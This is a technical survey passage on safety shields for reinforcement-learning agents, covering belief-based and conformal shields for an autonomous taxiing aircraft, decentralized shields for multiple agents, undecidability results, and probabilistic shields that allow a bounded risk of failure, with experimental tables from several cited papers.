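Which result is better depends on what happens when the shield gets stuck. A taxiing aircraft can stop and call a human operator, so getting stuck delays it. Scarbro and colleagues also suggest taking another picture. But each test run ended as soon as the shield got stuck, so the tests don't show how well any of these responses would work.

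The envelope shield needed 83 milliseconds per decision on TaxiNet, compared with 21 for the sampled beliefs and about 0.01 for a single belief. This is fast enough for many controllers, but each update requires at least two linear programs per state, and the programs grow with the number of states. The method was already impractical for CartPole, with 82 states, and for Refuel, with 344.

### The conformal shield in the same test

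In Scarbro and colleagues' experiments, raising the confidence level of the predicted sets from 95% to 99.5% reduced failures but made the shield get stuck much more often. At 95%, the shield completed more runs than one that relied on a single reading, but at higher levels it often completed fewer.

Scarbro and Mangal later compared this shield with theirs, using the same network and simulated images of a taxiway. These images were harder to interpret than the ones behind the TaxiNet results above, so the failure rates are higher:

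| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Conformal, 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Envelope, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |

The conformal shield could avoid most failures only by stopping nearly every run. It uses only the current image, whereas the belief-based shields combine the readings and actions so far. It also treats every state in the predicted set equally, however unlikely it is. The conformal sets came from the same image data throughout the comparison, so it did not test what happens when exchangeability fails.

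### Darkness and attackers

Error estimates made separately for each state still hold if the aircraft takes a different route, but not if the error rates themselves change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network read the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was left of the line and pointing straight, the network gave the correct reading for 475 bright images and "centred, heading left" for 39. For dark images, the counts were 125 and 765.

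They then calculated the worst-case probability of leaving the taxiway within 40 steps for an unshielded aircraft that was at least 90% likely to start centred and straight. The probability was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. A model that pooled all the images gave 31%, which is far too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. Intervals learned in daylight would not contain the error rates at night, and more daylight images would only make the intervals narrower.

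Scarbro and Mangal let the reading probabilities change at every step, as long as they stay within the intervals, so the envelope's guarantee holds even if an adversary adjusts them throughout the run. Their tests used a weaker adversary, which chose one unfavourable set of probabilities and kept it for the whole run. Against this adversary on TaxiNet, the envelope shield failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 34.5%.

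The shield does not protect against an attacker who chooses the camera's readings outright. Suppose the shield assigns equal probability to the aircraft being centred and being at the far right, pointing straight in both cases. The aircraft keeps going straight, so its position across the taxiway does not change. TaxiNet reads a centred aircraft as centred 84% of the time and one at the far right as centred 24% of the time, so each "centred" reading multiplies the odds in favour of the centre by 3.5. If the attacker supplies five in a row, the odds rise to more than 500 to 1, and the shield allows a right turn. If the aircraft is at the far right, that turn takes it off the taxiway.

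Five such errors in a row would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand, but an attacker who can manipulate the image or the network's output could produce them every time. The conformal shield has the same weakness, because manipulated images are not exchangeable with the calibration images.

Ordinary faults can have a similar effect. In the model, each error is independent of earlier ones, given the true states. But glare on the lens that causes one misreading will probably cause the next too. After one error, the probability of another may then be far above its interval, even if the average error rate is within it.

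A belief-support shield can withstand an attacker who picks any reading possible under its model, because it never excludes a state just for being unlikely. After five readings of "centred", the far right would still count as possible, so the shield would block the right turn. On the taxiing task, however, keeping every possible state leaves the shield with no safe action.

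## Several agents that see different things

In the cases so far, a single shield determined which actions were allowed. When several agents act at the same time without communicating, each needs its own shield, based on what that agent sees. Whether an action is safe may depend on what another agent does in the same step.

Suppose two vehicles, A and B, stand at opposite ends of a bridge that is wide enough for only one. Each can go or wait. A single shield that controlled both vehicles would allow every pair of actions except (go, go):

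(go, wait), (wait, go), (wait, wait).

If each vehicle chooses alone, any action that A's shield allows can coincide with any action that B's shield allows, so the possible pairs form the Cartesian product of the two sets of allowed actions. The three safe pairs do not form a product. The largest products they contain are {go, wait} × {wait} and {wait} × {go, wait}. One vehicle therefore has to give up "go" in advance, even though the other may then decide to wait.

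In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis describe this as giving one agent the right of way. Their algorithm starts from one safe joint action and adds actions for each agent, as long as every new combination is safe. The separate shields can allow almost as much freedom as a single shield. In a grid world where two robots with five actions each had to avoid colliding, a single shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate shields allowed 22.07.

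However, this method works only if all the agents observe the same safety-relevant information, so that each can work out what the others' shields currently allow.

### The product condition

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, drop this requirement. They first solve an ordinary safety game for an imaginary controller that sees the true state and chooses every agent's action. Let safe(q) be the set of joint actions that this controller may take in state q. Each agent i then gets a shield Dᵢ, which maps the agent's own observation to a set of actions. For every reachable state q, and all observations o₁, …, oₖ that the k agents can receive there, the shields must satisfy

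D₁(o₁) × … × Dₖ(oₖ) ⊆ safe(q),

and none of the sets may be empty. In other words, every combination of actions that the agents' own observations enable must be jointly safe.

Shields that meet this condition keep the agents out of bad states and never get stuck. This holds only if all the agents follow their shields, as Tripakis and Amato (2024) point out in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*. If A has the right of way and B ignores its shield, A's shield does not prevent a collision.

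### One action set for states that look alike

An agent's shield has to allow the same actions in all states that look the same to that agent. If the designer has chosen a safe product A₁(q) × … × Aₖ(q) for each state q, the shields are

Dᵢ(o) = ⋂ Aᵢ(q), over all states q in which agent i can observe o.

Suppose B cannot see through the fog at the bridge, but A can. B's observation is the same whether A is at the other end or miles away. If the designer gives A the right of way, B has to wait when A is there, so it also has to wait when A is not, and it can never cross. If B has the right of way, it may always go, and A waits only when it sees B. In this example, it is better to give the right of way to the vehicle that sees less.

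A poor choice can also leave an agent with no action at all. Melcer and colleagues describe two agents that each choose between actions a and b. The agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the two states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action as a, agent 2 needs a in the first state and b in the second, so its intersection is empty. If the designer instead fixes agent 2's action as a, agent 1 can choose a in the first state and b in the second.

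If neither agent could tell the states apart, no choice would work. Both states would still be safe for a controller that saw everything.

### Choosing for all states at once

The simplest method picks an arbitrary safe product for each state and fails if any intersection is empty. The number of combinations of choices grows exponentially with the number of states, so trying them all would take too long. Melcer and colleagues therefore use a satisfiability solver, the kind of program that found winning regions for single agents in grid worlds.

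They begin by listing the largest safe products for each state. To do this, they start with the product that allows every agent all of its actions, then go through the unsafe joint actions. If a product contains an unsafe joint action, they replace that product with smaller ones, each removing one agent's part of the action. At the bridge, removing (go, go) gives the two products above.

The formula has two kinds of variable. P(q, d) is true if state q uses product d, and E(i, o, a) is true if agent i may take action a after observation o. The values have to meet three conditions:

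1. Each state uses exactly one of its largest safe products.
2. If state q uses a product that leaves out action a for agent i, then E(i, o, a) is false for every observation o that agent i can receive in q.
3. For every agent i and observation o, E(i, o, a) is true for at least one action a.

Any solution gives a valid set of shields, but the formula does not favour shields that allow more actions. At the foggy bridge, the solver might return the solution in which B can never cross.

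The method can also report failure even when suitable shields exist. One reason is that it requires an allowed action in every state the imaginary controller could visit, including states the agents could have agreed to avoid.

### Adding a short history

An agent can distinguish more states if its shield also uses earlier observations. In one of the test tasks, two particles have momentum but observe only their relative position. Melcer and colleagues found no shields for this task that used only the current observation. Adding one earlier observation was enough, because the change in position reveals the velocity.

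The algorithm barely changes, since it can treat a short sequence of observations as a single observation. But the number of possible sequences grows quickly, as these figures for the flashlight environment described below show:

| Grid | Earlier observations | Variables in the formula | Time to compute the shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 0 | 15,106 | Under 0.1 s |
| 6×6 | 1 | 602,990 | 3 s |
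| 6×6 | 2 | 25.8 million | 273 s |
| 10×10 | 0 | 127,296 | 0.6 s |
| 10×10 | 1 | 5.8 million | 53 s |

### Robots with flashlights

In the flashlight environment, two robots have to reach their goals without colliding. Each must move at every step and normally sees only the adjacent squares. A robot can switch on a light that reveals the other robot up to five squares away, but the light lasts for one step and then takes several steps to recharge. The shields' model replaces the battery with the possibility that switching on the light fails.

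Two robots that cannot see each other might step into the same square. Without memory, they can rule this out only by following fixed traffic rules. For example, if both follow the same one-way loop through the whole grid, they never collide, but they may never be at their goals at the same time. A robot that remembers what it saw with its light can move more freely for a few steps.

The robots receive 100 points when both reach their goals and lose one point for each step before that, with later points counting for less. A pair that never finishes scores about −49. The table shows average scores for random starting positions. "Central" means a single shield that sees everything, and the numbers in brackets in the last column are violations per 100 test episodes.

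| Grid | Steps to recharge | No history | 1 earlier observation | 2 earlier observations | Central | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6×6 | 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 6×6 | 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6×6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10×10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | Not tested | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
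| 10×10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | Not tested | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |
| 10×10 | 4 | −171.7 | −55.1 | Not tested | 38.9 | 49.8 (6.4) |

The shielded robots had no violations in training or testing, while unshielded robots had hundreds of thousands during training. On the small grid, shielding reduced the reward somewhat, and the reduction grew with the recharge time. A longer history recovered much of the lost reward.

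On the large grid, using one earlier observation was enough to outperform even the central shield when the light recharged quickly, though each average comes from only ten training runs and the results varied widely. Melcer and colleagues suggest a possible reason, based on similar scores in the particle task. A central shield may make learning harder by allowing a move at one moment and blocking it at the next because of something the robot cannot see. With a recharge time of four steps, the separate shields kept the robots safe but left them unable to do their task, a result reported only in the paper's appendix.

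In an easier environment, the robots could always see each other within two squares. Robots further apart cannot collide in one step, so states that look alike allow the same moves, and even the arbitrary method succeeded. On one map with random starts, robots averaged 61.1 points with its shields and 45.0 with the solver's. Unshielded robots averaged 5.6, with 113 violations per 100 episodes. On another map, with fixed starts, robots averaged −2.4 with the arbitrary method's shields and 48.5 with the solver's. Melcer and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, since neither method looks for the shields that are best for learning.

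All these shields need a model of the environment. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis train shields without a model in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but their method assumes that every agent sees the full state. It also reduces violations without ruling them out.

### Shields that follow a plan

In a decentralised POMDP, several agents act together and each receives its own observations. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) build shields for these models from a plan that the designer writes. The plan specifies which states the system may enter next, and it can contain branches and loops.

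In the simplest example, two agents on a small grid see nothing. Their observations never change, so a shield without memory would have to allow the same actions forever. The plan instead lists three arrangements of the agents that lead them safely to their targets. Each agent's shield tracks the current step of the plan and allows the action for that step.

For more complicated plans, a program first builds a global shield, which tracks the current place in the plan and the states the system could be in. The global shield gives each agent a set of actions, chosen so that every combination of the agents' choices is safe. Each agent's local shield then tracks which situations of the global shield fit that agent's observations, much as a single agent tracks its belief support, and allows only actions that are acceptable in all of those situations.

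Yang and Yoshida tested two plans on random grids. The cautious plan says only that the system must always stay in safe states. The detailed plan has a separate branch for each combination of observations. The agents chose at random among the allowed actions, and these are some of the results for 4×4 grids:

| Agents | Plan | How far agents see | Collided | Shield had no action | All reached targets |
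|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No shield | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | Cautious | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | Detailed | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | Detailed | Nothing | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | No shield | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | Detailed | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | Detailed | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

No shielded agents collided, but Yang and Yoshida do not prove that this holds for every plan and model. The local shields follow the product condition as long as the global shield has safe actions for the true situation. But if the global shield has no safe action for some of the situations an agent considers possible, the agent's local shield uses only the others. The allowed actions may then be unsafe if the true situation is one of those left out.

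A designer can check a particular model with PRISM, a program that computes the highest and lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state over all the choices the agents could make. If the highest probability is zero, that model is guaranteed to be safe. It was zero for the two agents that see nothing.

Even in the runs where a shield had no action, the agents had a safe option. A collision in these grids means that two agents end up in the same cell, so it is always safe for everyone to stand still. The cautious plan mostly makes them do this. With the detailed plan, the program picks the largest safe product for each situation separately, and the choices for situations that look alike may have no action in common. Yang and Yoshida suggest using a satisfiability solver to make these choices together.

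### Why no algorithm can always find the shields

With a single agent, an algorithm can always decide whether a finite safety game with hidden states is winnable, although it may take exponential time. With two agents, knowing which states are possible is no longer enough for an agent to choose the right action, because that action may depend on what the other agent will do, and therefore on what the other has seen.

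No algorithm can decide for every finite game whether two players with different information have a joint winning strategy against the environment. Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard (2015), in *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies*, trace the first undecidability result of this kind to Peterson and Reif in 1979. Janin showed in 2007 that a joint winning strategy may need infinite memory.

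The problem becomes decidable if the agents form a hierarchy, in which each agent has all the information that those below it have. Berwanger and colleagues prove that the problem remains decidable if the hierarchy changes during play. However, each additional agent can add another level of exponential growth to the computing time.

Letting agents communicate doesn't always make the problem decidable. In *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied two processes that send each other everything they know in every round. At least one of the two messages always arrives, but a sender may not learn whether its own message arrived. They proved that the problem is undecidable, even for safety specifications, and checked the proof by computer. After r rounds there are 3ʳ possible patterns of delivery, and the proof uses this growing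 uncertainty to simulate a computer with unlimited memory. They also showed that, for a broad class of rules about which messages can get lost, the problem is decidable exactly when the processes can repeatedly reach agreement within a fixed number of rounds.

If the designer limits the shields to a fixed number of past observations, there are only finitely many possible shields, and the problem becomes decidable. But no algorithm can calculate in general how many past observations the shields need, because it would also solve the unrestricted problem, which is undecidable. If a search with two past observations finds nothing, a search with three might still succeed.

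## Safety with a small permitted risk

Most of the shields described so far rule out every failure possible in their model. When some risk is present almost everywhere, such a shield leaves the agent very few choices. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tests one on a slippery grid of 15 cells with a pit. Without a shield, an agent trained only for reward fell into the pit with probability 12.5%. The shield prevented all falls but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices. An operator willing to accept a 20% risk of a fall would not have needed to block anything.

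The alternative is to permit failure with probability at most p over the whole run. The transition probabilities then matter, unlike in a safety game. The risk of an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards, which is unknown when the shield allows or blocks the action.

### Delta-shields

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed comparing each action with the safest one available. As in the tempestpy library, the risk of an action is the probability of failure if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A delta-shield allows action a if

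δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action.

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1, not a transition function. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, with δ = 0 it allows every action, and with δ = 0.5 it allows actions with up to twice the lowest possible risk.

These shields worked well in simulation. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, a learning agent won 84% of its 300 training games with a shield and 4% without one. In a warehouse, a forklift that had to avoid other forklifts completed 71% of its training runs with a shield covering the eight crossings nearest the exit and 16% without one. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, neither agent won a game. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

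Jansen and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the test. It assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible later, but the shield does not enforce this. A series of bad choices can therefore still lead to failure with high probability.

Heck and colleagues show this with a process of three steps. At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a safe action or one that fails with probability 10%. The third step has an unavoidable 10% risk. Suppose the permitted risk is 20%:

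| First step | Second step | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 10% |
| Risky | Safe | 19% |
| Safe | Risky | 19% |
| Risky | Risky | 27.1% |

The limit on total risk permits one risky action but not two. At each of the first two steps, the safest action has a risk of 10% and the risky one a risk of 19%. A delta-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action both times, which exceeds the limit. If δ is above 10/19, or about 0.53, the shield blocks the risky action both times. No value of δ allows the risky action once and then blocks it, because the shield's decision at the second step does not depend on the first. A fixed limit on the risk of each action has the same problem. A limit of 20%, for example, allows the risky action both times.

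A delta-shield can also be too strict. If the safest action has no risk, the right-hand side of the test is zero, so for any δ above zero the shield blocks every action with any risk, as a shield that permits no failure would.

### Two safe policies that cannot both be allowed

Remembering the past solves the three-step example, but it is not enough in general. In another example from Heck and colleagues, the process first moves to a left or right branch with equal probability. In each branch, the agent can choose between a safe action that never fails and a fatal action that always fails. The permitted risk is 50%.

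| Policy | Action on the left | Action on the right | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fatal | Safe | 50% |
| 2 | Safe | Fatal | 50% |
| 3 | Fatal | Fatal | 100% |

Policies 1 and 2 are both within the limit. A shield that never interferes with a safe policy therefore has to allow the fatal action on the left, where policy 1 takes it, and on the right, where policy 2 takes it. But then it also allows policy 3, which mixes the two and fails for certain, because in any single run policy 3 does exactly what policy 1 or policy 2 would have done.

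Therefore, no shield can keep every agent within the limit and also leave every safe policy unrestricted. Heck and colleagues prove that such examples, with only five states and no cycles, exist for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 10%, for instance, it is enough to add a first step that leads to the two branches with probability 1/5 and to safety otherwise.

The cause is again limited observation. The shield has access to the current state and the run's full history, but not to what the agent would have done in the other branch. It needs that information because the permitted risk is an average over both branches. If no risk is permitted, every run has to be safe on its own, so the shield can check each run without information about the others. This is why the water tank's shield could be safe without blocking more than its model required.

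This is the same problem the two vehicles had at the narrow bridge, except that here one agent makes both decisions, in two branches that can never both occur. A safe shield must forbid the fatal action in one branch or restrict it in both.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can replace the missing information with an assumption about the other branches. Heck and colleagues describe two such shields, based on opposite assumptions.

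The optimistic shield works as if the agent acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the incurred risk:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(k) × (lowest risk after choice k − lowest risk before it).

Pr(k) is the probability of reaching the point where the agent makes choice k, and the lowest risk is the risk that remains if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows a choice if the total stays at or below p minus the lowest risk at the start. Otherwise it replaces the choice with a safest action.

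In the three-step example, the agent can add 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points of risk. A risky first action raises the lowest risk from 10% to 19%, which uses 9 of those points. A second risky action would add 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points, but only 1 remains, so the shield blocks it.

In the example with two branches, the agent may incur at most 50 points. The fatal action on the left incurs 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, which is exactly the limit. The same is true of the fatal action on the right, so the shield allows policy 3.

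An agent that randomises can exceed the limit even in the three-step example. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose its first action and always takes the risky action at the second step. The toss uses 4.5 points. The second step adds 4.05 points if the coin chose the risky action and 4.5 if it chose the safe one, so the shield counts at most 9 points. But the true total is 4.5 + 4.05 + 4.5 = 13.05 points, and the agent fails with probability 23.05%.

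The pessimistic shield works as if the agent took the worst possible action everywhere else. It permits a risky action only once the agent's choices have brought the worst possible total risk down to the limit. In the three-step example, the worst total is 27.1%, which is 7.1 points above the limit. A safe first action reduces it by 8.1 points, after which the shield allows any action. But the shield blocks a risky first action, even if the agent would have followed it with a safe one and stayed within the limit. In the example with two branches, it never allows the fatal action.

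Heck and colleagues prove that the pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit and that the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy. The pessimistic shield may interfere with a safe policy, but it blocks only behaviour that some unsafe policy could have produced. The optimistic shield does not guarantee that an agent stays within the limit, but it allows only behaviour that some safe policy could have produced in the run so far.

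### Saturated shields

A saturated shield is a safe shield that cannot allow another policy without becoming unsafe. In the example with two branches, there is a saturated shield for every q between 0 and 1. It allows the fatal action with probability at most q on the left and at most 1 − q on the right, so the total risk is at most 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 50%. With q = 1 it allows policy 1, and with q = 0 it allows policy 2.

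Unlike in a safety game that permits no risk, none of these shields is more permissive than all the others, so the designer has to pick one. The optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield does. Heck and colleagues conjecture that the pessimistic shield allows exactly the choices that every saturated shield allows.

They prove that a saturated shield exists for every finite MDP and every limit, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no way to compute one. Instead, they approach one step by step, using records of what an agent tried to do:

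1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a recorded choice, together with the history that led to it, and work out the worst total risk if the shield also allowed that choice.
3. If the total is within the limit, allow the choice from now on. Otherwise, leave the shield unchanged.
4. Continue with the next record.

Every intermediate shield is safe, so the procedure can stop at any time. The order of the records matters because allowing a useless risk early can use up the allowance for a useful one later.

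The offline version uses a log collected beforehand. The online version starts without data and updates the shield after each episode, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time but may allow it in later episodes.

Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. Suppose the agent follows policy 3 and the shield so far allows only safe actions. Whether the first episode goes left or right, an immediate update allows the fatal action in that branch, since the total risk is then 50%, and the agent fails. If updates happen only between episodes, the shield blocks the fatal action in the first episode and from then on allows it only in the branch the agent visited.

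### How much the shields allow

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four tasks: the grid with the pit, two drone delivery tasks, and power management for a battery-powered device. They tried three agents on each task: a greedy one that optimized only for reward, a timid one trained to avoid danger, and one that chose actions at random. They tested each agent on each task with three limits, for a total of 36 combinations.

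The table shows some of the results as pairs of percentages. The first is the probability of failure, and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The delta-shield in the table subtracts risks instead of dividing them, so it can allow some risk even where the agent could avoid it completely.

| Task and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | No-risk shield | Delta-shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
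|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, greedy | 10 | 12.5 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 20 |
| Power, greedy | 5 | 47.9 | 0 / 77 | 47.9 / 100 | 4.7 / 84 | 5 / 85 |
| Small drone grid, greedy | 20 | 24.0 | 0 / 21 | 24.0 / 100 | 16.0 / 54 | 20 / 66 |
| Large drone grid, greedy | 20 | 91.2 | 0 / 16 | 13.9 / 92 | 19.7 / 73 | 20 / 74 |
| Small drone grid, random | 20 | 96.2 | 0 / 72 | 5.2 / 84 | 0 / 72 | 0 / 72 |

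The delta-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It often behaved either like the no-risk shield or as if there were no shield. When it stayed within the limit, it sometimes allowed more than the new shields, as on the large drone grid. The pessimistic shield was almost as strict as the no-risk shield. The optimistic shield, which does not guarantee safety, was no better than the delta-shield on these tasks.

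The online and offline shields always stayed within the limit, and usually allowed more of the agent's choices than any other safe shield. They gained nothing with the random agent on the small drone grid, probably because it rarely repeats a history, and the shield needs a separate entry for each history. A version that ignores the history and makes one decision per state allowed 81% of that agent's choices, at a risk of 2.7%, but only 24% of the greedy agent's choices on the same grid.

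The main weakness of these shields is that they need data. Most of the offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 recorded choices, on models with 15 to 87,000 states. They took up to about 400 megabytes of memory, while the simpler shields took at most 14. Even the slowest could check about 700 choices per second.

### A budget that the agent divides

Another solution is to have the agent supply the missing information. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a violation budget, the probability of failure it is still allowed. The budget starts at p. With each action, the agent announces the budget it will have in each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. A failed state always counts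 as a budget of 1.

In the three-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the risky action first, its next budget v must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.2, so v is at most 0.111. That is enough for a safe second action, which needs 0.1, but not for a risky one, which needs 0.19. If the agent starts with the safe action, it can keep the whole 0.2 and take the risky action at the second step. The shield therefore allows the risky action at the first or second step, but not at both.

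The 2025 method requires exact transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a set P(s, a) for each state s and action a, containing all the probability distributions that might be the true one. This creates a game. At every step, the agent chooses an action and an adversary chooses a distribution from the corresponding set. The agent has to stay within the risk limit whatever the adversary chooses.

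As in the earlier games, the shield uses a safety automaton and a finite abstraction, and an observation map gives the current abstract state. A Pac-Man game with 28 free cells has up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for each position of the player and the ghost. The coins don't affect safety, so the abstraction leaves them out and has only 4,624 states.

Suppose the agent is in state s with budget y. It picks each action a with probability ρ(a), and assigns a budget vₐ(s′) to each state s′ that could follow. The shield allows this if

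Σₐ ρ(a) × max { Σₛ′ μ(s′) × vₐ(s′) : μ in P(s, a) } ≤ y,

and if vₐ(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′. The number β(s′) is an upper bound on the risk from s′ when the agent acts as safely as possible and the adversary does its worst. In words, the average budget after the next step must not exceed the current one, even under the least favourable probabilities.

In every state that has not failed, some action must also keep the worst-case average of the bound β over the next states at or below β's value in the current state. Ordinary value iteration, the usual method for computing such risks, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early would underestimate the risk. In 2025, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore used a version that gives an upper bound.

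### What the theorems guarantee

The 2026 paper proves two main results for this shield, provided that β at the start is at most p:

- **Soundness:** every agent that obeys the shield stays within the permitted risk, whatever the adversary does, and the shield never gets stuck.
- **Optimality:** for every safe policy, there is a policy that obeys the shield and earns almost as much reward.

The shield is sound because the average budget never rises. This average starts at p or below, and each failed run counts as 1 in it, so the share of failed runs cannot exceed p. The shield never gets stuck because every budget is at least β, and the condition on β ensures that any such budget permits some action.

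The possible loss in the second theorem depends on how exact β is. If d is the largest error in β, β₀ is its value at the start, and total rewards lie between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε, where

ε = d / (d + p − β₀).

This requires β₀ to be strictly below p. With p = 0.1, β₀ = 0.001, d = 0.001 and B = 1, the loss is at most 0.02. If β is exact, the agent loses nothing.

These results seem to contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, but the agent in the budget game gives the shield more information. In the example with two branches, the inequality becomes

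0.5 × v(left) + 0.5 × v(right) ≤ 0.5,

or v(left) + v(right) ≤ 1. An agent with policy 1 announces a budget of 1 for the left and 0 for the right, and an agent with policy 2 does the opposite. Both can follow their policies without interference. Policy 3 would need a budget of 1 on each side, so the shield blocks the fatal action on at least one of them.

The agent has to announce how it divides the budget before it knows which branch it will enter. The shield therefore has access to the risk the agent would take in the branch that does not occur, which is unavailable to the shields of Heck and colleagues. In this example, each division of the whole budget corresponds to one of the saturated shields, with q = v(left). The designer of a saturated shield fixes q in advance, whereas the agent in the budget game can choose q and learn which choice earns the most reward.

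Optimality therefore means that the shield accepts every safe policy with at least one division of the budget, though it may reject the same policy with another. For example, an agent that follows policy 1 but announces 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right cannot take the fatal action on the left.

### When the abstraction hides too much

For the optimality theorem to hold, the sequence of abstract states and actions that the shield observes must also determine the sequence of true states. This is always the case if the shield sees the full state.

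Suppose instead that the shield cannot distinguish the left branch from the right. Both offer the same two actions with the same effects, so merging them gives a valid abstraction. But the agent can then announce only one budget for both branches, and the inequality limits it to 0.5. Even an agent that can distinguish the branches may therefore take the fatal action with probability at most 0.5 in each. It cannot follow policy 1, although policy 1 is safe, because the shield does not have the probability of the left branch and so cannot verify that the policy is safe.

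The Pac-Man abstraction seems to meet the condition, because the player's past positions determine which coins are left. One of the media-streaming tasks in the experiments does not meet it. In that task, an agent fills a data buffer at one of two speeds, and high speed tends to raise a danger level. The shield has access to the danger level and the time but not to the buffer, which empties at random. The agent should ideally save the budget for moments when the buffer is nearly empty, but it cannot assign different budgets to states that the shield cannot distinguish. Soundness still holds in this task, but the theorem does not guarantee the best reward.

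### Probabilities learned from samples

The sets of distributions can come from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample each action many times in each state and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for every transition probability, as Scarbro and Mangal did for TaxiNet's reading errors. The set P(s, a) contains every distribution whose probabilities lie within these intervals. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, all the intervals contain the true probabilities, so the shield also keeps the agent within the limit in the real process.

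The amount of data affects what the shield can allow. Suppose that in the three-step example every risky step really does fail 10% of the time, that exactly 10% of the samples fail, and that the shield uses a separate 95% interval for each step:

| Samples per step | Highest plausible risk per step | Highest total with one optional risk | Result with a limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.8% | 38.9% | No shield exists |
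| 100 | 17.6% | 32.1% | Only safe actions |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 22.6% | Only safe actions |
| 20,000 | 10.4% | 19.8% | One risky action allowed |

With 50 samples, even the unavoidable third step might exceed the limit. The agent's true total risk is 19% if it takes one optional risk, so showing that the total is below 20% requires a lot of data.

Because samples alone cannot rule out a rare transition, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability. If this minimum is 5% and the lower ends of the intervals for the transitions already seen add up to more than 95%, the remaining probability is too small for another transition.

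The agent may lose reward because the probabilities are uncertain, but this loss is bounded and shrinks as the sets of possible probabilities become smaller. For rewards without discounting, the bound depends on how long a run takes to either fail or become permanently safe. The general estimate of this time grows exponentially with the number of states, so the bound is of little use for large models.

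### Tests with known and learned probabilities

In 2025, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with exact probabilities on tasks with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest task was a Pac-Man game whose safety abstraction had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agents stayed within the limits during and after training. Agents trained with two standard methods that build the limit into the learning process also seemed to learn to stay within it, but earned much less reward.

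In one of these tasks, the agent had to cross a grid with lava. The quickest route was straight ahead, and an unshielded agent learned it immediately. With a permitted risk of 1%, the shielded agent had to find a bridge or a way around the lava, so it learned much more slowly. It eventually earned almost the highest possible reward.

The 2026 experiments compared four shields: one with exact probabilities, one that treated estimates from samples as exact, and two robust shields that used intervals. One of the robust shields knew in advance which transitions were possible. The six tasks had the following limits:

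| Task | States that the shield tracks | Permitted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming with a limit on the use of high speed | 1,040 | 50% |
| Media streaming with a danger level | 2,222 | 50% |
| Grid with bombs | 225 | 50% |
| Grid where the agent must reach a medic after touching a bomb | 4,950 | 1% |
| Pac-Man | 4,624 | 5% |
| Pac-Man with unreliable moves | 4,624 | 50% |

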